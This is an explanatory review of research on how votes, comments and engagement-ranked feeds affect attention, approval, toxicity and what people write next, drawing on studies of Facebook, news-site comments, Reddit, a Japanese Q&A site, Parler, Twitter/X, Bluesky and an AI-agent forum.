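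In a companion survey, Donati and Song showed 3,868 Americans three posts with supportive comments, opposing comments or none. People looked at the posts for about 40 per cent longer when there were comments of either kind. Those who saw opposing comments had slightly less favourable attitudes to the organisation and its cause, by 0.12 standard deviations. The proportion willing to give the organisation some of their lottery winnings fell from 73 to about 68 per cent, and the average amount fell by about a tenth. Supportive comments had no clear effect on attitudes or donations.

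Engagement and support therefore moved in opposite directions, though in two different groups of people. An organisation that only wants money might still gain. If link clicks rise by 15 per cent and each visitor is 7 per cent less likely to donate, the number of donors rises by about 7 per cent. This calculation assumes the extra visitors are as generous as the others, which Donati and Song doubt because opposing comments attracted relatively more clicks in conservative areas.

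### Attention without approval

In the first stage of the Facebook study, more than nine in ten reactions to the posts in strongly Republican areas were supportive ones, such as likes and hearts, but only about a quarter of the comments were supportive. People also commented much less often than they reacted. A site that ranked these posts by likes would have treated them as popular, while ranking by number of replies would have rewarded them largely for annoying people.

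*Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of more than a million posts that linked to petitions on Change.org. Outrage helped the posts spread but didn't always bring in signatures. People often don't much like the things they share widely, which *Psychology of virality* (Rathje and Van Bavel) calls a "paradox of virality". Some share a post to mock it or warn others about it.

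A downvote button lets people who disapprove of a post lower its score. So the results from Twitter and Facebook don't carry over directly to Reddit, where provocation raises a post's score only if most of the people it provokes agree with the post.

Much less evidence comes from sites with downvotes, and it doesn't suggest that voters generally reward rudeness. In some subreddits, supportive and polite comments were far more likely to be highly upvoted, and Avalle and colleagues found that among toxic comments, the more toxic ones didn't get more upvotes. Both results concern tone, so they don't show whether a politely worded attack on outsiders earns more approval than a careful post about something else.

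One recent study of a voting forum compares approval with discussion directly, although its users aren't people. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, works like Reddit but is meant only for AI agents, programs that use a language model to post, comment and vote without a person directing each step. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts from its first eight months. They found that the average number of upvotes $U$ grew more slowly than the number of comments $n$:

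$$U \propto n^{0.79}$$

On average, a post with ten times as many comments as another had only about six times as many upvotes. Earlier research on people using Reddit found that ten times the comments went with about ten times the upvotes.

De Marzo and colleagues found that arguments don't explain the gap between comments and upvotes in long threads on Moltbook. Longer discussions contained more disagreement but also more agreement, so the balance hardly changed. The gap was, if anything, slightly larger in friendly discussions than in contentious ones. Counting downvotes made no difference either, because they made up only 0.31 per cent of votes. The gap also remained when the researchers compared posts of the same age and agents of similar standing, and they don't know what causes it.

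The finding therefore shows only that, on one forum, the number of comments was an increasingly poor guide to approval as discussions grew. It doesn't show that voters resist provocation, and the agents downvoted too rarely to test whether a downvote button makes a difference. The exponent for people on Reddit doesn't show whether provocation earns approval either. It is close to 1, which means that busy threads tend to have many upvotes, but it averages over furious arguments and friendly conversations.

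## How votes change what people write next

Authors also see the votes on their posts. If they learn from those votes, a community's voting habits affect what people write later as well as how current posts are ranked. Psychologists call this kind of learning *operant conditioning*, in which people repeat behavior that is rewarded and stop behavior that is punished. Votes improve a community this way only if voters reward good posts and downvoted authors respond by writing better posts or fewer of them, rather than arguing back.

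### Downvoted commenters on four news sites

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) tested how votes change what people write next in the comment sections of CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. The data covered about 42 million comments and 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013.

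The researchers measured a comment's reception by its share of upvotes. In a small survey, this share predicted how people would feel about a set of votes slightly better than the vote score did, and far better than the number of upvotes alone. If at least ten people had voted on a comment, the researchers counted its reception as negative when its share was in the lowest quarter for its site, and positive when it was in the highest. "Negative" is therefore relative to the site. On Breitbart, where nearly all votes were upvotes, the lowest quarter ended at 96 per cent, so a comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote fell into it.

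People who attract downvotes differ from people who don't, so the researchers looked for near twins. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes, $q$, from its wording alone, and treated this prediction as a measure of the text's quality. They then paired comments with almost identical predictions, one with a positive reception and one with a negative one. The two authors also had to be alike in how much they had written and how well their earlier comments had done. CNN supplied 35,640 such pairs. For each author the researchers compared the next three comments with the original one:

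$$\Delta = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + q_3}{3} - q_0$$

On all four sites, people wrote worse after a negative reception, but the quality of their writing showed no consistent change after a positive one. The effect was small, averaging a little under 0.2 and exceeding 0.06 on every site, on a scale where 0.1 usually counts as small and 0.3 as medium.

Downvoted authors also posted about 30 per cent more often than before. Authors with a positive reception posted 20 per cent more often, and those who got no feedback posted 15 per cent less often. (According to the paper's abstract, praise doesn't encourage people to write more, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 per cent increase.) In the following week, downvoted authors gave other people more downvotes. Voters also became harsher towards the downvoted authors. On CNN, these authors' later comments in the same discussion got a share of upvotes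 48 percentage points lower than predicted from their wording. Cheng and colleagues suggested that a community might do better to ignore bad posts than to downvote them.

The comparison depends on the matched pairs being alike, but the model that matched them was crude. It explained only about a quarter of the variation in human ratings of 171 test comments. Suppose two people write comments with similar phrases, but one of them is in a bad mood and being sarcastic. Voters notice the sarcasm and downvote that comment, while the model gives both comments similar scores. The sarcastic commenter, still in a bad mood, then writes three openly rude comments, which the model scores lower. Measured quality falls after the downvotes, even though the downvotes didn't cause the fall.

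A quarrel confined to one discussion can't explain the whole result, because the drop was about as large when the next comments appeared under other articles. But a bad week could affect someone's comments under every article. Assigning votes at random would rule out that explanation. Muchnik and colleagues did this on a similar site, but they studied the ratings of the comments they voted on rather than what the commenters wrote next.

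### Drops in Reddit karma

Deolankar, Fong and Sriram (2026) got a more encouraging result in *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation*. According to Dolan (2026) in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, they followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. They collected nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 subreddits and tracked each comment's score for two weeks.

They used a quirk in how people read numbers instead of looking for twins. Most people pay more attention to the first digit than to the rest, so a fall in karma from 101 to 99 looks worse than a fall from 102 to 100, though both are losses of two points. Which side of a round number someone lands on is largely luck. So if people with the more noticeable loss then behave differently, it is probably because they noticed it, not because they are the sort of people who attract downvotes.

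This is a cleverer comparison than matching, but it applies to fewer people, mainly those who check their karma and whose total is near a threshold. A user with 5,400 karma, for example, has to lose more than 400 points before the first digit changes.

People who lost a noticeable amount of karma were more likely to post again. Fong told Dolan that they kept posting more until their karma returned to its earlier level, and the researchers think these users were repairing their reputations. They kept commenting in the subreddits where they had lost karma and also tried new ones, which is evidence against the fear that downvotes drive people into communities where everyone agrees with them.

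To study tone, the researchers used Google's language software to identify the topics in each comment and estimate how strongly the writer felt about them. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*, an account of an earlier version of the study, explains that they made a different comparison, between comments whose scores fell below zero and the same user's other comments whose scores fell without changing sign. When a comment that fell below zero had expressed strong feeling about a topic, its author tended to write about that topic more mildly the next time it came up. Upvotes had no equivalent effect.

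This result leaves out people who stopped commenting on the topic, and they may include the angriest. An unusually heated comment also tends to be followed by a calmer one, whatever its score. Comparing each user's comments with one another corrects for this only if the comments that fell below zero were no more heated than the user's other comments. The researchers were unsure whether the pattern would hold for politics, religion or sport.

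### Why the results differ

The two studies agree about how much people post. The Reddit study found that downvoted users posted more than users who got no feedback, according to its abstract, which is reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu's *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation* found that criticism kept people on a restaurant-review site better than silence did. Favourable attention also has a large effect on output. Srinivasan (2023) analysed more than two billion Reddit posts and estimated that people whose posts reached the top fifth for upvotes posted 183 per cent more a day for the next month. People seem to post more when they get any attention, so downvoting is a poor way to make someone leave.

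The studies disagree only about what people wrote.

| | Four news sites | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as negative feedback | Share of upvotes in the site's lowest quarter | A noticeable loss of karma, or a score that fell below zero |
| Amount of posting afterwards | More | More |
| What the researchers measured in the text | Whether the wording usually earns upvotes | How intense the feeling was |
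| Change in the text | Slightly worse | Milder, if the original was intense |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the different outcomes in the third row. Someone who goes from writing furious comments full of useful detail to writing a sullen "fine, whatever" has become milder, but their comments have become worse. Neither outcome is quite the same as quality. The news-site model learned which phrases a community upvotes, so it would give a lower score to a well-argued defence of an unpopular view, and the Reddit software would not score a comment higher for being right.

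The second important difference is what the author stood to lose. A comment on Reddit whose score falls below zero has more downvotes than upvotes, whereas a comment on CNN could have 70 per cent upvotes and still count as negative. Reddit also displays a running total that a user can try to restore, and Fong expects the results to carry over mainly to places where users have some kind of reputation. An author on a news site without such a total would have less reason to be conciliatory.

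The methods may also matter, since hidden differences between the twins could have produced the news-site result by themselves. Determining how much each explanation contributes would require applying both text measures to the same comments.

Other evidence from Reddit suggests that downvotes don't calm everyone. In the site's three most popular subreddits in October 2018, votes helped predict the mood of later comments for 14.5 per cent of sampled active users. Upvotes preceded more positive comments and downvotes preceded more negative ones. This need not contradict the softer tone, because a comment can be negative and mild, but an average may hide a minority who react badly and a majority who hardly react at all. Downvoted comments there also drew more engagement than upvoted ones, so a person who mainly wanted attention was getting it.

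None of this settles what would happen without downvotes. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) reports that after one review site disabled downvotes, it had fewer reviews but their content was better.

### A Japanese site introduces likes

The cleanest way to learn how voting affects a community is to introduce it where there was none. Goto and Tsuru (2025) studied a case close to this in *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*. One of Japan's largest question-and-answer sites had no way to rate posts until noon on 26 June 2018, when it gave every user 39 "tokens" without warning. Users could award them to any question or answer, and got a fresh 39 every Monday. The number a post had received appeared beneath it, so the tokens worked like likes. On 20 September the site announced that people could exchange the tokens they had received for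 shopping coupons, at an average of 6.76 yen each. The post with the most tokens in the data received 345, worth roughly 2,300 yen.

The researchers scored each answer by its resemblance to answers that moderators had removed. Software represents every word as a list of numbers, arranged so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Averaging the words of an answer $p$ gives a vector $\mathbf{v}_p$, and averaging the removed answers gives $\mathbf{v}_{\text{toxic}}$. The toxicity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

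$$\text{toxicity}(p) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_p \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{toxic}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_p\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{toxic}}\rVert}$$

Likes might also have changed the questions people asked, and provocative questions attract provocative answers. The site closed each question after 15 days, which let Goto and Tsuru avoid this problem. They used only questions that were already open when the change came, and compared the answers each question received before and after it.

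They expected likes to matter most to people who want approval, so they divided the users in two. Those with a public profile on another social network counted as approval-seekers, and the rest served as the control group. If $T$ is a group's average toxicity, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = (T^{\text{public}}_{\text{after}} - T^{\text{public}}_{\text{before}}) - (T^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - T^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}})$$

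This comparison cancels out anything that made everyone ruder that fortnight. Toxicity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when the tokens arrived and by 0.49 when they became worth money. If toxicity scores follow a bell curve, the first change would move a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, and the second to about the 69th. Moderators also became more likely to remove these users' answers. The chance of removal averaged 3.2 per cent before the tokens arrived and rose by about one percentage point afterwards. It rose by 1.5 points after the coupons, though the second estimate is less certain.

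The control group hardly changed, and the best evidence is that the gap opened within days of each announcement. But both groups' scores were apparently near neutral just before the coupons arrived, so the effect of the tokens alone may have worn off over the summer.

### Misperceived legitimization

Toxicity seems to have been a poor way to get likes. Goto and Tsuru report that after each change, public-profile users gained likes from other toxic users but lost them from everyone else, including the people whose questions they were answering, and ended up with fewer overall. After the tokens arrived, the published figures show likes per answer rising by 0.078 from toxic users, falling by 0.022 from non-toxic users, and falling by 0.017 in total. As plain counts, the first two figures would make a net gain. The researchers may have scaled each outcome separately, but the overall loss of likes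 is less certain than the rise in toxicity.

The researchers use *misperceived legitimization* to explain why people who want approval do something that loses them approval. Some people hold back harsh opinions because they think others would object. Then they see a harsh answer with several likes on the site's front page. The likes may come from a handful of like-minded users, but these people take them as the view of the whole community and stop holding back.

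If this is right, seeing toxic answers should lead people to write their own only when the answers they saw had likes, and the people affected should be those who were previously restraining themselves. The researchers therefore estimated $\delta$ separately by what was on the front page when each person visited, and again for three kinds of user.

| | Tokens arrive | Tokens earn coupons |
|---|---|---|
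| All answers | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| *On the front page:* no toxic answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxic answer without likes | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toxic answer with likes | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| *Type of user:* no removed posts, but writes like those who have some | 0.11 | 1.28 |
| No removed posts and writes differently | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Has had posts removed | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The pattern matches the theory's prediction. What a visitor saw was partly luck, because the front page changed quickly, but a front page with no toxic answers may be typical of quiet hours, when different people are online. If the groups don't overlap, the sample sizes imply that about three quarters of the answers written after the tokens arrived came from people with a liked toxic answer on their front page. That would mean either that such answers were remarkably common within days or that the label "toxic" was loose.

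### Whether public profiles reveal a wish for approval

The whole design depends on treating a public profile as a sign that someone wants approval. Public profiles were defined broadly. A user qualified by linking to a social media account or merely by having the same username as an account elsewhere, and 59 per cent did. The site let people register through an existing account such as Twitter, which often carried the username over, so many "approval-seekers" may have registered that way just because it was quicker. They would also have been accustomed to like buttons, and might have begun to behave as they did on Twitter once the site looked more like it.

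Goto and Tsuru tried to rule out such explanations by looking at people who had not posted from their public accounts for a year. These people have a profile but presumably aren't trying to attract an audience, so they should not have become more toxic. The estimates were −0.05 for the tokens and 0.00 for the coupons, neither clearly different from zero.

The result of zero for inactive users suggests that they became more toxic too, even though they had no audience to win over. The test seems to have used the full sample, in which case the comparison group included the active public-profile users, who had become more toxic. Their increase would have raised that group's average by roughly 0.3 after the coupons. If inactive users had stayed the same, their estimate should have been about −0.3 rather than zero.

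The results may also reflect a change in who was answering. About 78 per cent of users answered only once in each month-long window, and the analysis did not compare each person with their own earlier answers. It therefore mostly compares people who answered in the fortnight before a change with different people who answered in the fortnight after it. The researchers checked that the two groups' login rates, ages and experience stayed stable, but people can log in as usual and become more or less inclined to answer. There is a hint of this in the table, where the estimates for all three types of user when the tokens arrived are far below the overall 0.22. This gap would appear if a larger share of the public-profile answers now came from people who already wrote harshly, although the three estimates need not average out exactly to the overall figure, and the researchers may have rescaled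 the scores for each type.

The tokens, and especially the coupons, still seem likely to have made the site's answers more toxic. It is much less certain that they did so by corrupting people who crave approval.

### Rewarding hate and outrage

In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) looked for the same process among people whose posts were already hateful. They tested communication researcher Joseph Walther's theory that people post hate mainly to win praise from those who agree with them, which implies that upvotes should lead them to post more hate. They used about 110 million messages posted between August 2018 and January 2021 on Parler, a lightly moderated network used mostly by American conservatives. About 3.7 million of the messages counted as hate speech because they contained at least one of 1,598 slurs and similar terms.

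The table shows what happened after a person's hateful messages received more upvotes than usual for that person. Posts went to followers and could receive only upvotes, while comments could also receive downvotes.

| Period | Hate in later posts | Hate in later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Next message | Less | Very slightly less |
| Next week | More | More |
| Next month | No clear change | No clear change |
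| Next three months | No clear change | Less |
| Next six months | No clear change | Less |

The effects were tiny. Suppose someone's next post has a 10 per cent chance of containing hate speech. An unusually well-received hateful post (one standard deviation above that person's average) would lower the chance to about 9.6 per cent. For comments, the chance would stay at almost exactly 10 per cent. With so many messages, even differences this small can be statistically significant.

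Markowitz and Taylor suggest that upvotes take time to arrive, so a person's next message may come too soon to show their effect. That would explain why the sign changes after a week, but not why it changes back. The weekly increase could also occur even if upvotes had no effect. The researchers added up the upvotes on all of a person's hateful messages that week, and someone who writes more of them will usually collect more upvotes. If a heated news story lasts two weeks, that person will write more hateful messages in both weeks whether or not anybody upvotes them.

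Downvotes slightly changed how strongly upvotes predicted further hate. Over periods of a week or more, upvotes were a weaker predictor for people whose hateful comments had received more downvotes. For the same person's very next comment, upvotes were a stronger predictor when there had been more downvotes.

Other studies that Markowitz and Taylor review had mixed results. On Gab, a similar network, likes on hateful posts predicted neither the toxicity of the author's next post nor toxicity over the following three months. On X, likes did precede more hate. Brady and colleagues found in 2021 that people expressed more moral outrage after their earlier posts earned approval, such as likes and shares. Among more than 1.2 million tweets by American politicians, the uncivil ones got more likes, and the politicians apparently learned to be uncivil more often.

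One way to reconcile these results is that votes change behaviour when people learn something new from them, though nobody has tested this directly. On the Japanese site, likes showed users for the first time what others would approve of, and users who had already broken the rules hardly responded. Someone posting slurs on Parler probably knew the audience well and so learned little from another twenty upvotes.

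### How ranking changes the supply of posts

Engagement ranking adds to these rewards by giving successful posts a larger audience. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argued that research on feeds has concentrated on whether they change readers, but that ranking also rewards certain messages and teaches people what kinds of posts will spread. This gradually changes what is available to read. On this view, an experiment that finds no change in readers' opinions doesn't show that ranking is harmless.

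The usual experiment changes the feed for only a small share of readers, so it could hardly detect a change in what people write. Suppose an author has 1,000 readers, of whom 5% react to an angry post and 3% to a calm one. An angry post then gets 50 reactions and a calm one gets 30. Researchers give 1% of the readers a different feed, in which 4% react to either kind of post. The author now gets an average of 49.9 reactions to an angry post and 30.1 to a calm one. However long the experiment runs, the author has no reason to write differently, and the readers with the new feed are still choosing from posts written for the old one.

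The political scientist Kevin Munger reached a similar view when writing about Meta's experiments with its feeds. His model of social media suggests that audience feedback to people who post has by far the largest effect.

Feedback can change the mix of posts on a site even if no one changes how they write. Suppose two authors each write ten posts a month, one always angry and one always calm, and only the angry one receives praise, while the calm one gets no response. With the changes that Cheng and colleagues measured, 20 per cent more posting after praise and 15 per cent less after silence, the angry author would write 12 posts the next month and the calm one 8.5. The angry share would rise from 50 to 59 per cent, and to about 67 per cent if the same thing happened again the month after. It is unknown whether such effects accumulate on real sites, and the possible fading on the Japanese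 site is a reason for doubt.

Ranking may also be less responsible than Clementson's argument implies. Across several platforms, including some without a ranking algorithm, a given user's lower-quality news posts attract more engagement on average than the same user's better ones. Readers on those sites would be rewarding authors for lower-quality posts even if every feed were in reverse-chronological order. Ranking could still strengthen this incentive by showing the posts that attract more engagement to more people.

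A longer experiment wouldn't necessarily help. On the Japanese site, answers changed within days, and the change was visible because everybody got the tokens at once. To measure how ranking affects what people write, researchers would have to change the feed for most of an author's audience, for example by choosing whole communities at random. This would be fairly easy on a site made up of separate forums but much harder on X, where audiences overlap.

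## Whether engagement-ranked feeds show more hostility

It is much easier to measure which existing posts a ranking selects than how it changes what people write. Researchers can collect a ranked feed and a plainer one at the same moment and count the angry posts in each. Three studies since 2023 have compared feeds in roughly this way, two on Twitter (now X) and one on a smaller network. The two that measured anger or outrage found more of it in the ranked feed. The size of the difference, and what researchers can conclude from it about engagement, depend a good deal on the feed chosen for comparison.

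### Two Twitter feeds for the same reader

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about each tweet from both sets, in shuffled order. People could take part once in each of four short periods, and they took part 1,730 times in total.

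Each person judged both feeds in one sitting, so differences between people and the effects of their mood that day cancel out. The table shows how far the ranked feed differed from the chronological one on each measure, in standard deviations of that measure in the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
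|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

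Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed out-group hostility, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. For every ten political tweets, the ranked feed therefore had about one more angry tweet and slightly less than one more hostile tweet. This difference sounds much smaller than 0.75 standard deviations, probably because a mildly annoyed tweet and a furious one count the same in the percentages.

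Half the political tweets in the chronological feed were angry. Engagement ranking made the feed angrier, but most of the anger would have been there without it.

Readers may misjudge how angry an author is, especially an author from the other party. Milli and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with labels from GPT-4, a language model, and found the same pattern. GPT-4 couldn't see the pictures or follow the links, but that weakness is different from a reader's partisanship, so the agreement is reassuring.

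The researchers expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter tested changes to its ranking partly by whether people came back. But readers reported more of all four emotions. Happiness and anxiety each rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so ranking had apparently selected tweets that were more stirring in general as well as angrier.

The participants were younger than Twitter's American users as a whole, and more of them were Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in a national survey). They also had to read and rate every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. That probably affects the figures for readers' feelings more than those for the tweets' content.

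### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Defenders of engagement ranking can respond to these results by arguing that people may want angry tweets. Someone who follows a political commentator may prefer the commentator's angriest posts, and a chronological feed gives them no way to express that preference.

Milli and colleagues tested this by asking participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The ranked feed scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one across all tweets, but 0.18 lower on political tweets. Its small overall advantage therefore probably came from nonpolitical tweets. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the site, so on politics it seems to have held their attention with tweets they would rather not have been shown.

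The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the twenty or so tweets already collected. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest scorers made up the new feed. The researchers broke ties at random. For example, if six tweets scored 1, eight scored 0 and six scored −1, the new feed contained the six that scored 1 and four picked at random from the eight that scored 0.

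This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But participants had achieved this mainly by rejecting tweets from the other side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's own side fell, while the share attacking the other side stayed about the same. The feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

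Giving people what they ask for may create an echo chamber. Tweets from the other side made up 16 per cent of political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed and 11 per cent in the chronological one, while the share from the reader's own side hardly differed (50 and 48 per cent). Some of the extra hostility in the ranked feed may therefore have come from opponents attacking the reader's side, which is unpleasant to read but does give the reader some contact with the other side.

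Earlier research on Facebook found, by contrast, that ranking by engagement increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. The researchers attributed the increase to quick, unreflective clicking. On political Twitter, the bias toward one's own group persisted when people stopped to think about each tweet, so at least some of it seems deliberate.

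The increase in tweets from people's own side may be smaller on a real site. Each participant's ranking drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking, so someone who would have welcomed a civil argument from the other party may not have had one available. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility instead of at random. That greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

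### Three feeds on Bluesky

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment in which the researchers wrote the ranking rules themselves, whereas those who studied Twitter could only observe what its ranking selected. William Brady, who had also worked on the estimates of moral contagion, and ten colleagues used Bluesky, a network much like Twitter that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. They recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

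One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, imitating X and Meta (Facebook's owner). Another, the baseline, showed the newest posts first. The researchers designed the third, "diversified extremity", to limit the influence of extreme and very prolific users. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed the participants every week.

The engagement-ranked feed contained more toxic posts than the chronological feed, and more posts that were moral, emotional or about people's own group. The largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, at roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), a second account from the same university, reports a 57.3 per cent increase in political posts after the election. The figures may differ because the posts were counted differently, or because the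 80 per cent applies only to outrage.

These percentages are increases from a baseline, so they don't mean that 80 per cent of posts were outraged. Kellogg Insight reports that nearly a quarter of all posts on Bluesky used political language and 6 per cent were toxic. If the chronological feed had the same mix, about 24 of every 100 posts would have been political. A 57.3 per cent increase would raise that to about 38, and an 80 per cent increase to about 43.

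Both groups lived through the same election, so the news alone can't explain why the gap between their feeds widened after it. Ranking by engagement probably responded to the change in people's mood. When many users are upset, upset posts collect reactions faster, so the ranking shows more of them. Whatever the reason, a study that runs for two weeks without a major event could miss much of the effect.

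Milli's team measured a smaller relative change. The share of political tweets that were angry rose from 52 to 62 per cent, an increase of about a fifth, and the share that were hostile rose by a similar proportion. Those figures cover only how heated the political tweets were, while the Bluesky figures also capture a shift from other subjects to politics. The ranking formulas differed too. The Bluesky formula was an imitation, and it might have selected fewer heated political posts if it had included X's heavy penalty for "not interested", or more if it had included X's reward for replies.

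### What Bluesky users noticed and did

People with the engagement-ranked feed came to think that others in their network were more hostile to the opposing party, especially after the election, and they overestimated that hostility. (Whether ranking changes readers' own political attitudes is a separate question.)

Users also misjudged how others felt about toxic posts, but the two accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, which would mean they thought toxicity was more acceptable than it was. Kellogg Insight says they thought it was less acceptable than it was. Kellogg Insight's version is more likely to be right, because both accounts call the result unexpected or curious, and one would expect seeing more toxicity to make it look normal. Brady's explanation also fits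 only that version. He suggests that toxic posts often appear alongside many objections, so readers conclude that their network disapproves.

The participants' own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly, and hardly anyone in the experiment reacted to the contentious posts. But a ranking can draw on other people's reactions as well as the reader's own, and a small group was producing most of the extreme posts and most of the reactions to them. A reader who never interacted with an angry post could therefore still get a feed full of them. Germano's model of likes and shares describes much the same process, in which committed users push items up a list that everyone else then reads.

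The lack of change in posting doesn't show that ranking leaves authors alone, because the participants' own followers mostly kept their usual feeds.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

The "diversified extremity" feed reduced toxic posts and moral outrage compared with the engagement-ranked feed. This result is less impressive if the researchers designed the feed to show fewer toxic posts, and descriptions of the design differ. Northwestern University says the feed demoted "super-posters", made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight says the feed only limited the accounts that engagement ranking usually promotes, and had no instructions to moderate content.

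If the formula included a toxicity score, a less toxic feed only shows that the formula worked. The result is more interesting if the formula used only information about accounts, because it would mean that a small number of people supply much of the toxicity in a ranked feed, and that a site could reduce it without judging what individual posts say. Brady favours the second description, and said that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself". The university's wording about toxic posts may describe what the researchers hoped would happen rather than part of the formula.

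Limiting how often each account can post could be enough to reduce toxicity, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people post in a network. Of these, 95 write two posts a day each, of which 2 per cent are toxic, and the other five write 40 a day each, of which 30 per cent are toxic. The 95 produce about four toxic posts a day, and the five produce 60. Limiting everyone to two posts a day, which doesn't require anyone to read the posts, would cut toxic posts from about 64 in 390 to about seven in 200, or from 16 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent.

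After the election, people with this feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed did. This is evidence against the common argument that platforms must show divisive posts to keep their users happy. It is weaker evidence against the argument that platforms must do so to keep people scrolling, since enjoyment and time spent can differ, as they seem to have for political tweets on Twitter. The result also may not hold on other platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left and people who chose a small alternative to X might like a calmer feed more than most people do.

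It is also unclear whether the diversified feed was better than a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Northwestern University says both feeds showed less contentious content and gave users a positive experience, but its specific comparisons for toxicity and enjoyment are between the diversified feed and the engagement-ranked one. A site that only wanted to avoid the effects of engagement ranking might get much of the benefit by turning the ranking off, though it would then have no filter.

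### Posts that clash with a reader's values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at a different kind of mismatch on X. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 basic values, such as tolerance, tradition and the enjoyment of life. They also installed an extension that collected posts from their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user follows. The researchers scored the values expressed in the posts and checked which values were associated with a higher chance of a post reaching "For You".

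People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the posts X amplified tended to conflict with those values. Three of the researchers wrote in The Conversation, in an article reprinted by Stuff, that X was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It tended to push down posts about caring for others, including distant strangers, and about reliability and the environment.

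The team's explanation is based on replies. People usually responded to a post by liking it, and they mostly liked posts they agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media, and were often to posts that clashed with people's values. X gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like, so it keeps showing people the sort of post they argue with.

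Replies are rare, but they could still strongly affect ranking because the published weights count a reply far more than a like. Suppose a user makes 1,000 interactions, of which 68 are replies and, for simplicity, the rest are likes, and X predicts both accurately. With the weights Twitter published in 2023, replies would contribute 68 × 13.5 = 918 to the scores of the posts involved and likes would contribute 932 × 0.5 = 466, so replies would supply about two thirds of the total. With the weights of August 2026, replies would contribute 340, or about 42 per cent. The participants' feeds date from between those two releases, so the true figure for them is unknown.

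The distinction between liking and replying is easy to lose. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an announcement from one of the researchers' own institutes, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers' article says that people engage with plenty of agreeable posts and that only their replies lean towards disagreement. If so, a site might fix much of the problem by giving replies less weight, rather than having to give up on engagement altogether.

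### Another explanation for the clash

Epstein and colleagues observed feeds without changing them, so the reply explanation is plausible but unproven. The clash between feeds and users' values was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats' replies, which went to posts further from their own values. But the values X promoted were tradition, rules and security, which American conservatives tend to stress more than liberals do. If X showed everyone more conservative posts for a reason unrelated to replies, Democrats' feeds would still clash with their values more than Republicans' feeds would with theirs. Epstein told 404 Media that there might simply be more right-wing content on X, and declined to speculate further.

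The two explanations can both be true, and they could reinforce each other, since Democrats who see more conservative posts have more of them to argue with. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by setting the reply weight to zero for some randomly chosen users. If replies drive the clash, it should shrink for those users and stay the same for the rest.

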